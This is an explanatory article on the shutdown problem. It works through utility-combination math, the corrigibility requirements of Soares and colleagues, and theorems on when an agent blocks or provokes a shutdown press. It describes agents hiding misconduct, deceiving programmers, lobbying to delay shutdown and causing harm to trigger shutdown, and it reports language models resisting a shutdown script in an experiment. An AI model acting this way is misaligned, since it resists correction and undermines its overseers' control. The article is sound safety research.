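# Combining a normal utility function with a shutdown utility function

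## The two goals, the button and the five requirements

In the shutdown problem, a designer builds an artificial agent to do a job, expects to have described the job imperfectly, and so wants a button that makes the agent stop. The designer has one scoring rule for how well the job gets done and another for how well the agent shuts down, and must combine them into a single rule. An agent maximizing the combined score should do its job, stop when somebody presses the button, and leave it to people to press the button. Stuart Armstrong posed the problem in a 2010 technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues then set out the small formal model and list of requirements that later authors have built on in *Corrigibility* (2015). "Corrigible" is their word for an agent that tolerates or assists outside correction, including attempts to alter it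 or turn it off.

### Utility and expectation

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent rarely knows which outcome an action will bring, so it compares actions by their expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines expected utility as the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to it.

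Take an agent that packs crates in a warehouse, with a utility function that counts the crates packed by evening. The staff have a switch that cuts its power, and the agent puts the chance that they use it first thing in the morning at 50%. If they do, it packs nothing. If they don't, it packs 12 crates when deliveries are full and 8 when they are thin, and the two are equally likely. The expected utility of simply getting on with the work is

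0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 12 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.

A conditional expectation is the same kind of average taken over only some of the cases. To find the expected number of crates given that nobody uses the switch, we drop the cases in which somebody does and scale up the remaining probabilities until they add to 1, which gives 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 8 = 10. The overall figure of 5 is the average of the two conditional expectations, 10 without the switch and 0 with it, each weighted by the probability of its condition.

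Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, never changes which action is best. Other changes can, even if they keep the outcomes in the same order. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the probability of rain is 60%, and a walker assigns a utility of 0 to getting wet, 5 to carrying an umbrella and 10 to walking dry without one. Taking the umbrella is better, with an expected utility of 5 against 4 for leaving it at home. If the utilities are changed to 2, 4 and 8, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is now better, with an expected utility of 4.4 against 4. The best action therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, which becomes important when a designer has to put two separate utility functions on one scale.

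### Why the agent resists the switch

The normal utility function, written U_N, is the designer's rule for ordinary work. In the warehouse, U_N is the crate count, which mistakenly subtracts nothing for goods the agent breaks by rushing. The staff want a switch because of mistakes like this.

An agent that maximizes U_N alone has a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose it can spend part of the morning hiding the breakages. It then packs an average of 9 crates instead of 10 if nobody cuts the power, but the chance of a power cut falls from 50% to 10%. Hiding the breakages has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1, compared with 5 for not hiding them. Saying that the agent has a "reason" or an "incentive" to do something means only that the action raises the expected value of the function it maximizes. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, similarly treats talk of what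 an agent wants as shorthand for how it acts.

The sum contains no term for survival. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same point about an agent that produces paperclips, which resists shutdown because it expects fewer paperclips if somebody turns it off. Even a goal as simple as fetching a user coffee implies avoiding shutdown, as Yudkowsky (2016) observes in *Shutdown problem*. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had argued more broadly that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless the designer explicitly counteracts them.

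Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximizes a function U and learns that its programmers meant it to maximize U\*. The agent judges the proposed change to U\* by U, and by that measure the change is usually bad. Even though it knows about the mistake, it therefore has an incentive to prevent the correction, and possibly to deceive the programmers about the need for one.

### Why a shutdown routine in the code does not last

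A programmer would naturally write a routine that halts the agent when somebody presses a button. This is enough for limited systems. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them. The difficulty arises with an agent that can read and rewrite its own code.

Arbital gives the argument in terms of reflective consistency. Let P be source code that explicitly represents a goal U and is well suited to achieving it. P is reflectively consistent if, when given the chance to rewrite itself, it finds no rewrite that serves U better. Suppose P is reflectively consistent and the programmer adds a shutdown routine, producing P′. P′ still represents U and searches for ways to increase it, but it is no longer well suited to U, because the routine will sometimes halt the work. The search can find the option of deleting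 the routine, and if the agent correctly predicts how the routine affects U, that option scores higher than leaving it in. In the warehouse, if the routine is the only thing that can stop the agent and deleting it has no other effect on the count, deletion raises the expected number of crates from 5 to 10.

The argument assumes that the agent can edit its code, understands what the routine does, and has a goal that does not favour the routine. A designer of capable agents can't rely on the first two being false, and so has to change the goal. If U rewards shutdown after a button press, the agent has a reason to keep the routine, and would write one if it were missing. Researchers therefore look for a combined utility function, starting with the obvious one, which uses U_N when nobody presses the button and a shutdown score when somebody does.

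Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the underlying claim about goal preservation on a formal footing. In their model every action also selects the policy, or the utility function, that the agent will use at the next step. The outcome depends on how the agent values its future:

- An agent that scores the future by whatever utility function it will have by then does best to give itself a function that returns the maximum for everything.
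- An agent that forecasts as though its present policy will stay in force, whatever it does to itself, is indifferent to rewriting its code and may damage itself by accident.
- An agent that foresees the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its current utility function makes only harmless changes.

They prove that every policy the last kind of agent rewrites itself into still acts optimally by the original function, at least on the path the agent actually follows. They also point out that if the original function was wrong and the designers try to replace it, the agent will resist. The theorem assumes an agent that already acts optimally, so strictly it covers the refusal to adopt a shutdown routine, while Arbital's argument covers the removal of one already installed. Both rely on the same comparison. The model also assumes that the agent knows exactly which of its actions modify it,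 which Everitt and colleagues would like to see relaxed.

### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues reduce the situation to three steps. The agent first takes an action, a1, from a finite set. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o, which shows whether they pressed it. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2. The agent assigns a probability, p(o ; a1), to each observation given each first action, so its first action may change how likely it thinks a press is. It maximizes the expected value of a function U(a1, o, a2). The designer's only task is to write that function.

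In this model, shutting down is one of the agent's available second actions, and the agent chooses it only if U ranks it highest. No outside mechanism cuts the power. If the designer set U equal to U_N, the warehouse agent would observe a press and keep packing. It would have no reason to hide the breakages, since a press would not reduce its utility.

The agent plans by working back from the end. For every combination of first action and observation, it finds its best second action:

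A2(a1, o) = the a2 that maximizes U(a1, o, a2).

It then puts those answers into the evaluation of each first action, and picks the a1 that maximizes

the sum, over all observations o, of p(o ; a1) × U(a1, o, A2(a1, o)).

The agent takes its first action before it observes whether the button has been pressed, so the probability of a press matters a great deal to that choice, but not to the second. What the agent expects to get after a press affects whether it first acts to make a press more or less likely, and this causes most of the trouble with shutdown buttons. A designer might hope to build an agent that does not look ahead in this way. Thornley, who calls the assumption that the agent does look ahead Backward Induction, replies that an agent that violated it would not think even one step ahead, and that it is hard to see how such an agent could be useful.

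The warehouse example fits the model if we replace the power switch with a button that the agent can observe. Suppose the agent has three possible first actions, and the probabilities are the same as before. The one new action is to leave broken goods where they will alarm the staff.

| First action | Expected crates if no press | Chance of a press |
|---|---|---|
| Work as usual | 10 | 50% |
| Hide the breakages | 9 | 10% |
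| Display the breakages | 9 | 90% |

Hiding the breakages is a blocking action, which gives up some U_N to make a press less likely. Displaying them is a provoking action, which gives up some U_N to make a press more likely. Soares and colleagues note that these definitions do not capture manipulation exactly. An agent that takes extra trouble to make its helper programs obey the button may reassure the programmers and so make a press less likely. That would count as blocking, though nobody would object to it. There is also some manipulation that fits neither definition.

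### The five requirements

Soares and colleagues ask at least five things of the combined function U:

1. U must reward shutting down after a press. An agent that registers the signal and goes on packing crates breaks this requirement.
2. U must give the agent no incentive to prevent a press. Guarding the button is the crudest breach. Thornley lists others: hiding behaviour that people would dislike, misleading arguments, promises and threats, recruiting other agents to stand in the way, building a decoy button.
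3. U must give the agent no incentive to cause a press. A breach might be a mechanical arm that pushes the button, or, for an agent that can't reach it, some act alarming enough to make the staff push it.
4. U must reward building helpers and successors only so far as they obey shutdown commands too. Suppose the warehouse agent writes the software for a fleet of packing robots and leaves out the stop signal. After a press its own computer halts and the robots keep packing. The requirement also covers an agent that rewrites its own code.
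5. Otherwise, the agent should maximize U_N. A machine that never does anything satisfies everything above and fails here.

These requirements constrain what U rewards, so they are stricter than requirements on behaviour. An agent that would gain by blocking the button fails the second requirement even if it cannot block it.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that passes the first test and fails the second. The agent runs a car factory. Each petrol car earns it 2 points until people press a "stop petrol car production" button and loses it 2 points afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1 point. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of the sixth time step. The agent can also build nine petrol cars in a step instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later press. It switches to electric cars as soon as the button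 is pressed, so testing only the button would not reveal a problem. But in every run where lobbying had any effect, the agent lobbied, and when its influence was strong enough, it delayed the press for the whole life of the factory.

The fifth requirement makes the problem both hard and worth solving. Thornley points out that if designers can only build agents that shut down reliably and do little else, developers may choose to build useful agents that don't shut down reliably. In his version of the problem, the agent must shut down when the button is pressed, must not try to prevent or cause a press, and must otherwise pursue goals competently. The fourth and fifth requirements conflict, because making sure that its helpers obey the button takes time and effort that an agent could spend on increasing U_N. Soares and colleagues leave open how much U_N it should give up to do this.

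The five requirements do not fully define corrigibility, so they are more useful for ruling out a design than for showing that it is corrigible. Soares and colleagues also want a corrigible agent to repair a broken safety measure, or at least report it, which is not among the five. Holtman, who presents a design meant to satisfy all five, mentions a case from later work in which an agent provably meets every requirement and is still less corrigible than people would like.

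### What the model takes for granted

The designer's second scoring rule is the shutdown utility function, U_S. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers already have one, which they call an unrealistic assumption. If the agent runs on one computer and has had little effect on the outside world, shutting down can mean saving its state to disk and turning off the power. But if the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the unfinished work would keep parts of the agent running for days. Yudkowsky adds that a sound U_S must not reward an agent for leaving behind a hidden copy of itself to finish the job, or for seizing every resource it can to make certain that it stays off. He treats finding U_S and combining it with the normal utility function as separate problems, and the five requirements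 concern only the second.

Soares and colleagues did not expect anyone to fit such a button to a real agent. They chose shutdown because it is a crude form of correction and simple enough to analyse completely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where three of the four worked, now regrets the choice of example. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the online resources for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the real subject is an agent that lets one more yes-or-no answer from people shape its preferences without tampering with the answer, and suggests that a better name would have been "preference-learning problem". It compares the utility functions to the frictionless planes in a physics textbook.

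People disagree about whether the idealization is a good one. When *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 forum post, reprinted that account, several readers objected that people, animals and current language models all routinely depart from expected-utility maximization, so conclusions about the idealized agent may not apply to them. One reply was that the theorems about idealized agents are still the best available for modelling rational choice. The objection concerns how far the results apply to a given trained system. It doesn't affect their validity, because they are about agents assumed to maximize expected utility.

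### Penalties and uncertainty

One of two apparent shortcuts to a combined function is to keep U_N and subtract penalties for deceiving people, blocking the button, building helpers without buttons, and so on, but this fails if the designer's definitions miss a harmful option. For the earlier agent whose power the staff could cut, hiding the breakages was worth 8.1 and honest work 5, so a penalty of more than 3.1 on hiding them makes honest work the better choice of the two. But the agent might also be able to pack the fragile goods while the staff are at lunch, with the same effect on its output and on the chance of a power cut as hiding the breakages. If the designer's definition of "hiding" misses this option, it is still worth 8.1, and the agent takes it.

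Soares and colleagues argue that, in general, a penalty for deception leaves the agent's incentive to mislead the programmers in place and directs its search towards unusual ways of influencing them that fall outside the definition of deception. They object to the search even if it is likely to fail, because designers should not build a program that they expect to look for ways of doing harm. They compare this to a toaster that burns the bread, which should not be fixed by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

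Everitt and colleagues find a related problem with penalising self-modification. Some modifications are desirable, such as one that speeds up computation and leaves behaviour essentially the same, and it may be hard to write a penalty that exempts exactly those. Thornley extends the concern to agents that acquire their aversions in training. Developers can give lower reward whenever an agent blocks access to the button, but they can't tell whether it has learned a general aversion to interfering or only separate aversions to the tricks they tested. They also can't tell whether the aversion is strong enough to hold when the agent has an unusually large amount to gain by interfering. He concludes that such training can be at most part of a solution.

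The other shortcut is to make the agent uncertain about its own utility function, so that it can learn from being corrected. Soares and colleagues accept that such an agent may change its apparent preferences as evidence comes in. But it still needs a fixed rule for turning evidence into a goal, and the programmers may have got that rule wrong. They imagine an agent told to maximize people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers assume they can always steer it by expressing displeasure. The agent would willingly investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist being turned off to stop it from drugging them.

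One commenter on Arbital's page doesn't find this decisive, and thinks a principled treatment of uncertainty about values would probably produce the right behaviour towards the button, provided researchers can solve the rest of the control problem. This objection depends largely on that proviso. A designer who could rely on the rule for learning values to be right would have much less need of a button, and Soares and colleagues want a button that still works when the rule is wrong.

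## Writing the button into a single utility function

The crudest way to combine two scoring rules is to add them. The designer picks a weight w between 0 and 1 and sets

U = w × U_N + (1 − w) × U_S.

In the warehouse, let U_N now give ten points per crate, so a full day of packing is worth 100 points and a day on which the agent shuts down is worth 0. Let U_S give 50 points for shutting down and 0 for continuing to pack. If w is 0.5, packing scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 and shutting down scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25, so the agent packs. If w is 0.2, packing scores 20 and shutting down scores 40, so the agent shuts down. The two options score the same when w = 1/3. For any other w, pressing the button doesn't change what the agent does, because none of the numbers in the calculation depend on whether the button is pressed.

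This agent has no reason to prevent or cause a press, since a press doesn't affect its score. But it ignores the button if the weight w is above 1/3 and never does any work if w is below 1/3. Tuning the weight can't fix this, so the button has to appear in the formula.

### The switched combination

One way to bring it in is to let the weight depend on the button, so that w is 1 without a press and 0 after one. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write the rule in this form. They use H for the human's request, which is 0 if the human asks for shutdown and 1 otherwise. In the notation used so far, their formula is

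U = H × U_N + (1 − H) × U_S,

and one of the two terms always drops out. Soares and colleagues write the same rule case by case:

- U(a1, not pressed, a2) = U_N(a1, not pressed, a2)
- U(a1, pressed, a2) = U_S(a1, pressed, a2)

This is the switched combination, which Arbital calls "naive compounding". The agent maximizes the single function U from the start, and U's value depends partly on whether the button is pressed, so a press doesn't replace the agent's utility function. An agent that maximized U_N alone until the press, and then had it replaced with U_S, would resist the press as it would any other change of goal. Under the switched combination, a press also brings some utility, and the amount depends on U_S.

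Soares and colleagues start with a very simple U_S. After a press, it assigns c_high to any second action that counts as shutting down and c_low to any other, where c_high > c_low. They assume that the designer can say which actions count, and that the agent can always take at least one of them.

The requirement to shut down after a press is then easy to meet. Once the agent observes a press, only U_S matters, even if continuing to pack might still be worth 100 points of U_N. The most U_S it can get is c_high, by shutting down. Any gap between the payoffs for shutting down and not shutting down is enough, because the agent in the model maximizes exactly. Payoffs of 50 and 49 lead to the same choice as 50 and 0, or 0 and −1,000.

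Carey and Everitt's shutdown function is of this last kind. It gives zero utility for shutting down and a penalty of k for failing to. The penalty depends on whether the system and any helpers it has built have actually shut down. They distinguish this from the agent's decision to shut down, because an earlier action may have made that decision ineffective. The simple U_S depends only on the agent's last action, so it would give c_high to a warehouse agent whose own computer halts while its robots keep packing.

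### What a first action is worth

To choose its first action, the agent works back from the end. If there is no press, it will take the best second action by U_N. The value it then gets is

v_N(a1) = U_N(a1, not pressed, A2(a1, not pressed)).

If there is a press, it will shut down and get c_high. It never expects to get c_low, so c_low drops out of the planning, and a single letter c can stand for the shutdown payoff. With only two possible observations, the general sum from the three-step model has two terms:

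expected utility of a1 = P(not pressed ; a1) × v_N(a1) + P(pressed ; a1) × c.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explainer of the 2015 paper, compares this to a casino game that pays either $100 or $10. The game is worth $25 on average if the player must roll a six to win the $100, and $55 if a coin flip decides it. A player who could choose would take the coin flip, but would give it up for a game with a 75% chance of $90 and a 25% chance of $10, which is worth $70. The agent faces a similar gamble, with v_N and c as the prizes. The designer fixes c in advance, but the agent's first action affects both v_N and the odds.

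Like the plain sum, this formula has two scores and two weights that add up to 1. In the plain sum, the designer picks constant weights, but here the weights are the agent's own probabilities, which its first action can change. The agent can therefore do better either by packing more crates, which increases v_N, or by shifting probability towards whichever of v_N and c is larger. The designer wants only the extra crates, so one later proposal puts constant weights on the pressed and unpressed cases.

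Economists and decision theorists have long studied "moral hazard", where choosers can influence the events that determine their payoffs. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives the example of a manager who will receive $100 if one of her employees gets a promotion. She has a reason to promote the employee, and reversing the payoffs would give her a reason not to. Likewise, an insurer that pays too much for a burnt house may make its customers careless, or even tempt them into arson. Decision theorists often avoid this complication by assuming that the chooser has no such influence. A designer can't assume this about a shutdown button, because the staff are supposed to press it in response to what the agent does.

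An advantage of weighting by real probabilities is that it gives the agent some reason to prepare for a press. Suppose a more careful U_S is 100 if the agent and all its robots stop, and 0 if the robots carry on. Giving the robots a stop signal lowers U_N from 100 to 95, and the chance of a press is 50% either way. The agent expects 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 100 = 97.5 with the signal and 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 without it, so it includes the signal. If the chance of a press were only 1%, it would expect 95.05 with the signal and 99 without, and would leave it out. The switched combination can therefore reward building obedient helpers, but the reward shrinks as a press becomes less likely.

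### The running example

The warehouse choices, at ten points a crate, are a small example for comparing ways to combine the two utility functions. The numbers are invented.

| First action | v_N | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working openly | 100 | 0.5 | 50 + 0.5c |
| Blocking | 90 | 0.1 | 81 + 0.1c |
| Provoking | 90 | 0.9 | 9 + 0.9c |

As before, blocking means hiding the breakages and provoking means displaying them. The last column comes from the formula for a first action. For example, the value for blocking is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × c.

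*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates Thornley's version of the problem with the same three options. The agent can prevent a press, leave the button alone or press it, and the probabilities of a press are f, g and h respectively, with f < g < h. Thornley assumes the agent doesn't care about tampering for its own sake. In the warehouse, however, the agent loses a crate by tampering, so it tampers only if the change in the odds is worth more than 10 points.

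Thorstad objects that such models leave out what an agent could learn from being asked to stop. A request from people is evidence that continuing would turn out badly, and an agent that took this into account might favour shutdown. An agent that cared about people's wishes might also comply simply because they asked, even if it would otherwise prefer to continue. Both replies require a U_N that includes harm to people or respect for their wishes. The warehouse agent's U_N counts only crates, so the agent treats a request only as evidence that a button press has become more likely. Thorstad is criticising the use of these models to argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and he is right that anyone making that argument has to defend their assumptions about what agents care about. But a designer who wants the button to protect against mistakes in U_N can't rely on either reply.

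### Why the scale of the shutdown payoff matters

Multiplying any utility function, including U_S, by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the preferences it represents. Since the simple U_S has only two values after a press, any two numbers represent the same preferences as long as c_high is the larger. The designer therefore can't determine from U_S alone how large c should be.

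In the switched combination, however, the agent weighs c against v_N, which comes from a different function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar difficulty in comparing two people's utilities. If utility measures only each person's own preferences, a 10 for Alice need not equal a 10 for Bob. Similarly, U_N and U_S don't determine how many crates a shutdown is worth. The designer sets this, perhaps without noticing, by writing both functions into one formula.

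Suppose the designer starts with c_high = 50 and c_low = 0, then doubles U_S twice. The table gives the expected utility of each first action.

| c | Working openly | Blocking | Provoking | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 86 | 54 | Blocking |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 99 | Working openly |
| 200 | 150 | 101 | 189 | Provoking |

All three versions of U_S represent the same preference for shutting down, and all three agents shut down after a press. Before the press, one agent hides its breakages, one gets on with its work, and one displays its breakages. The exact point at which the choice changes depends on how much utility the agent loses by tampering and how much tampering changes the odds of a press.

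Adding a constant can do the same. If the designer adds 150 to both of the original payoffs, making them 200 and 150, the agent goes from blocking to provoking. The constant can also be added to U_N. Take the agent with c = 100, which works openly, and suppose somebody resets the crate counter to include ten crates from the day before. Every v_N rises by 100. An agent maximizing U_N alone would behave as before, but under the switched combination working openly is now worth 150, blocking 181 and provoking 109, so the agent has a reason to hide its breakages.

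Only the relative scale of the two functions has this effect. If the designer multiplies both U_N and U_S by ten, or adds the same constant to both, the ranking of first actions stays the same.

The scale of c also matters only because the agent can change the odds. If the chance of a press were 50% whatever the agent did, working openly would be worth 50 + 0.5c and each of the other actions 45 + 0.5c, so the agent would work openly for every value of c. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains a more general result. When a chooser can't influence events, a change in the probabilities can be exactly offset by a change in the scale of the utilities in each event. An observer who sees only choices can't distinguish someone who gives two events equal probability from someone who gives them probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 but has utilities 3/2 times as large in the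 first event and 3/4 times as large in the second. When the probabilities vary from action to action, a single rescaling generally can't offset the differences for every action.

This makes a badly scaled c hard to find by testing. If the designer tests the agent somewhere it can't affect the chance of a press, the versions with c = 50, 100 and 200 all pack crates until somebody presses the button and then shut down. They behave differently only when the agent can influence the staff.

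## How a wrongly scaled payoff makes the agent block or seek the press

As the shutdown payoff rises from 50 to 200, the warehouse agent switches from hiding its breakages to displaying them. Soares and colleagues prove that for any blocking action, the agent will prefer it to ordinary work if the shutdown payoff is low enough, and that for any provoking action, it will do so if the payoff is high enough. They write out the first proof and call the second symmetric. Both proofs use only the formula for the expected utility of a first action, and both give the exact payoff at which the agent's preference changes.

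### When the payoff is too low

Call the action the designer would like the agent to take the default. In the warehouse, this is working openly. A blocking action has a lower v_N than the default and a lower chance of a press, so two positive numbers describe the trade:

- cost = v_N(default) − v_N(block), which is the U_N the agent gives up;
- δ = P(pressed ; default) − P(pressed ; block), which is the fall in the chance of a press.

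Hiding the breakages has a cost of 10 and a δ of 0.4. According to Theorem 1, blocking has a higher expected utility than the default whenever c is below a certain threshold.

The proof starts with the expected utility of blocking:

P(not pressed ; block) × v_N(block) + P(pressed ; block) × c.

Blocking moves an amount δ of probability from the pressed case to the unpressed case. We can therefore write P(not pressed ; block) as P(not pressed ; default) + δ, and P(pressed ; block) as P(pressed ; default) − δ. Collecting the terms that contain δ gives

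P(not pressed ; default) × v_N(block) + P(pressed ; default) × c + δ × (v_N(block) − c).

In the first term, replace v_N(block) with v_N(default) − cost. The parts that contain neither the cost nor δ now add up to the expected utility of the default, so

EU(block) = EU(default) − P(not pressed ; default) × cost + δ × (v_N(block) − c).

Blocking is better exactly when the last term is larger than the one before it. Dividing by δ and rearranging, this happens when

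c < v_N(block) − P(not pressed ; default) × cost / δ.

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on c, so the right-hand side is the threshold, and the theorem is proved.

In the warehouse, the threshold is 90 − 0.5 × 10 / 0.4 = 77.5. At that payoff, working openly and blocking are both worth 88.75. At c = 0, working openly is worth 50 and blocking is worth 81. The difference of 31 comes from the two terms in the proof. By blocking, the agent loses 10 points in the 50% of cases where nobody would have pressed the button, an expected loss of 5. In another 40% of cases, it gets a day's packing worth 90 instead of a shutdown worth 0, an expected gain of 36.

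This agent still shuts down after a press, as long as failing to shut down scores below 0, so it meets the first requirement, but it violates the second.

The threshold depends on how well the blocking action works. If hiding the breakages lowered the chance of a press only from 50% to 49%, the threshold would be 90 − 0.5 × 10 / 0.01 = −410, so an agent with c = 0 would not hide them. Theorem 1 therefore implies only that for each blocking action some payoffs are low enough to make it attractive, not that an agent with a particular payoff will block its button.

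Soares and colleagues point out that a low enough payoff can have this effect even if U_N penalizes resistance. Suppose U_N subtracts a further 40 points for hiding the breakages, which brings v_N(block) down to 50. The threshold falls to −12.5, so at c = 0 the agent works openly. But if the designer then subtracts 50 from both values of U_S, which doesn't change the preferences U_S represents, working openly is worth 25 and blocking is worth 40, so the agent blocks.

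### When the payoff is too high

A provoking action also has a lower v_N than the default, but it raises the chance of a press. The loss in v_N is now v_N(default) − v_N(provoke), and δ is the increase in that chance, P(pressed ; provoke) − P(pressed ; default). By Theorem 2, there is a threshold above which provoking has the higher expected utility.

This time it is easier to write the default in terms of the provoking action's probabilities. Compared with provoking, the default has an extra δ of probability in the unpressed case and δ less in the pressed case, so

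EU(default) = P(not pressed ; provoke) × v_N(default) + P(pressed ; provoke) × c + δ × (v_N(default) − c).

The expected utility of provoking is

EU(provoke) = P(not pressed ; provoke) × (v_N(default) − cost) + P(pressed ; provoke) × c.

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

EU(provoke) − EU(default) = δ × (c − v_N(default)) − P(not pressed ; provoke) × cost.

This is positive exactly when

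c > v_N(default) + P(not pressed ; provoke) × cost / δ,

and again the right-hand side doesn't depend on c.

The agent prefers displaying the breakages to working openly when c is above 100 + 0.1 × 10 / 0.4 = 102.5, where both actions are worth 101.25. At c = 200, working openly is worth 150 and displaying the breakages is worth 189. By displaying them, the agent expects to gain 0.4 × 100 = 40 from the extra chance of a shutdown and to lose 0.1 × 10 = 1 in crates.

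The payoff has to fall 22.5 points below the 100 points of an ordinary day's work before the agent blocks the press, but rise only 2.5 points above 100 before the agent provokes it. Both kinds of tampering make the agent lose 10 points, but only if nobody presses the button, which happens 90% of the time after blocking and only 10% of the time after provoking. (Theorem 1's threshold can also be written as v_N(default) − P(not pressed ; block) × loss / δ, which is 100 − 0.9 × 10 / 0.4, or 77.5 again.) Between 77.5 and 102.5 the agent works openly. Thornley has since proved more general theorems that apply to agents other than expected-utility maximizers.

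### The same trades in a casino

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* gets both results using the example of a gambler who values every dollar equally and holds a gamble with a large prize and a small one, so the proofs don't rely on anything specific to shutdown buttons.

The gambler may give up part of the large prize for a better chance of winning it, as in the earlier swap that raised the average winnings from $55 to $70. If v_N is the large prize and c the small one, the agent blocks the press for the same reason, accepting a slightly worse day's packing to make it more likely that it gets to pack at all.

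Giving up part of the small prize can also be worthwhile if it makes the large one more likely. A 60% chance of $1,000 with $10 otherwise is worth $604. If the chance of the $1,000 rises to 70% and the small prize falls to $5, the gamble is worth $701.50. Here c is the large prize and v_N the small one, so the agent provokes the press by giving up crates that it probably won't be packing anyway.

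Such trades are not always worthwhile. Raising the chance of winning $100 from 50% to 60% lowers the average from $55 to $20 if the loser must pay $100 instead of receiving $10. If the two prizes are equal, the gambler never gains by paying to change the odds. Suppose a red box and a blue box each hold $100 and a coin toss decides which one the gambler gets. Raising the chance of the red box to 75% while cutting the blue box to $90 lowers the average from $100 to $97.50. Likewise, the agent tampers because v_N and c differ.

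Soares and colleagues start with a tampering action and find payoffs that make it attractive, whereas the guide starts with two unequal payoffs and finds a change in their odds that would make tampering worthwhile. The guide's version is more useful to a designer who has already chosen c. As long as c and v_N differ and the better outcome isn't already certain, the agent would gain more from some possible tampering than it would lose by doing it, even if it has no such action today.

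### Which actions the theorems cover

Each theorem compares the default with one costly action, and blocking and provoking don't always coincide with manipulation.

An honest action can meet the definition of a provoking action. Suppose the warehouse agent stops packing for half an hour to tell the staff that it has been breaking goods. It packs fewer crates and makes a press more likely, so the action counts as provoking, but most designers would welcome it. Thorstad omits the ban on causing shutdown requests from his version of the problem for a similar reason. He doesn't assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

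An agent can also manipulate people without giving up any U_N, in which case the manipulation isn't a blocking action. Suppose packing the fragile goods while the staff are at lunch is slightly faster because nobody is in the way, giving a v_N of 105 and a 10% chance of a press. Even at c = 100, this is worth 0.9 × 105 + 0.1 × 100 = 104.5, compared with 100 for working openly, so the agent packs the goods when the staff can't see it. An agent might also arrange for people to press the button on bad days and leave it alone on good ones, without changing how often they press it overall.

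The theorems also cannot explain why an existing system resists shutdown. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 managed to keep answering problems between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models if the instruction explained how to comply or gave the reason for the shutdown. If a low payoff had caused the resistance, a clearer explanation of how to comply should not have removed it. Unclear instructions are therefore a better explanation than the mechanism in Theorem 1, at least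 for those models.

### Doing harm to get the button pressed

An agent that seeks a press will press the shutdown button itself if it can reach it, which makes the agent useless but not obviously dangerous. Soares and colleagues are more worried about an agent that can't reach the button. People press the button when they see the agent behaving badly, so the agent can get a press by behaving badly on purpose.

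In the warehouse example, this incentive can be strong enough to make the agent choose a more destructive action. At c = 200, displaying the breakages is worth 189. If the agent could instead wreck the day's stock, v_N would fall to 0 but the chance of a press would rise to 99%. Wrecking the stock would then be worth 0.99 × 200 = 198, so the agent would prefer it.

Penalties in U_N do little to stop the agent from seeking the press, because under the switched combination U_N counts only if nobody presses the button. If U_N subtracts 300 points for displaying the breakages, three times the value of a full day's work, v_N falls from 90 to −210. But displaying them is still worth 0.1 × (−210) + 0.9 × 200 = 159, more than the 150 for working openly. If an action is alarming enough to make a press certain, no penalty in U_N, however large, changes its expected utility.

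The designer could instead put the penalty in U_S, assigning a lower payoff to a shutdown that follows deliberate harm. This works only for the kinds of harm the designer thought to include. In a model with more than three steps, if the penalty also covered accidents, an agent that had accidentally done damage would expect a low payoff for shutting down. That could give it a reason to block the button just when people most wanted to press it.

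### Making shutdown the goal on purpose

Some people have proposed deliberately building an agent that seeks shutdown. The forum post *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* recommends making shutdown the agent's ultimate goal and its task secondary. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) develops the idea in more detail. Its proposed agent has shutdown as its only final goal, and people make it useful by putting obstacles in the way of shutdown and removing them once the agent has done some work.

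In the warehouse, this would mean dropping U_N. The agent would get 100 points if it has been shut down by evening and 0 otherwise, and the staff would promise to press the button once the day's orders are packed. If packing leads to a press 95% of the time and displaying the breakages leads to one 90% of the time, the agent packs, even though it places no value on crates.

Goldstein and Robinson call such obstacles an "unfriendly environment". Ideally, the agent would also be able to get past them if it developed a dangerous ability. For example, developers worried about hacking could lock the button in a safe that can be opened only by cracking its codes, and developers worried about internet access could put the shutdown procedure on a website.

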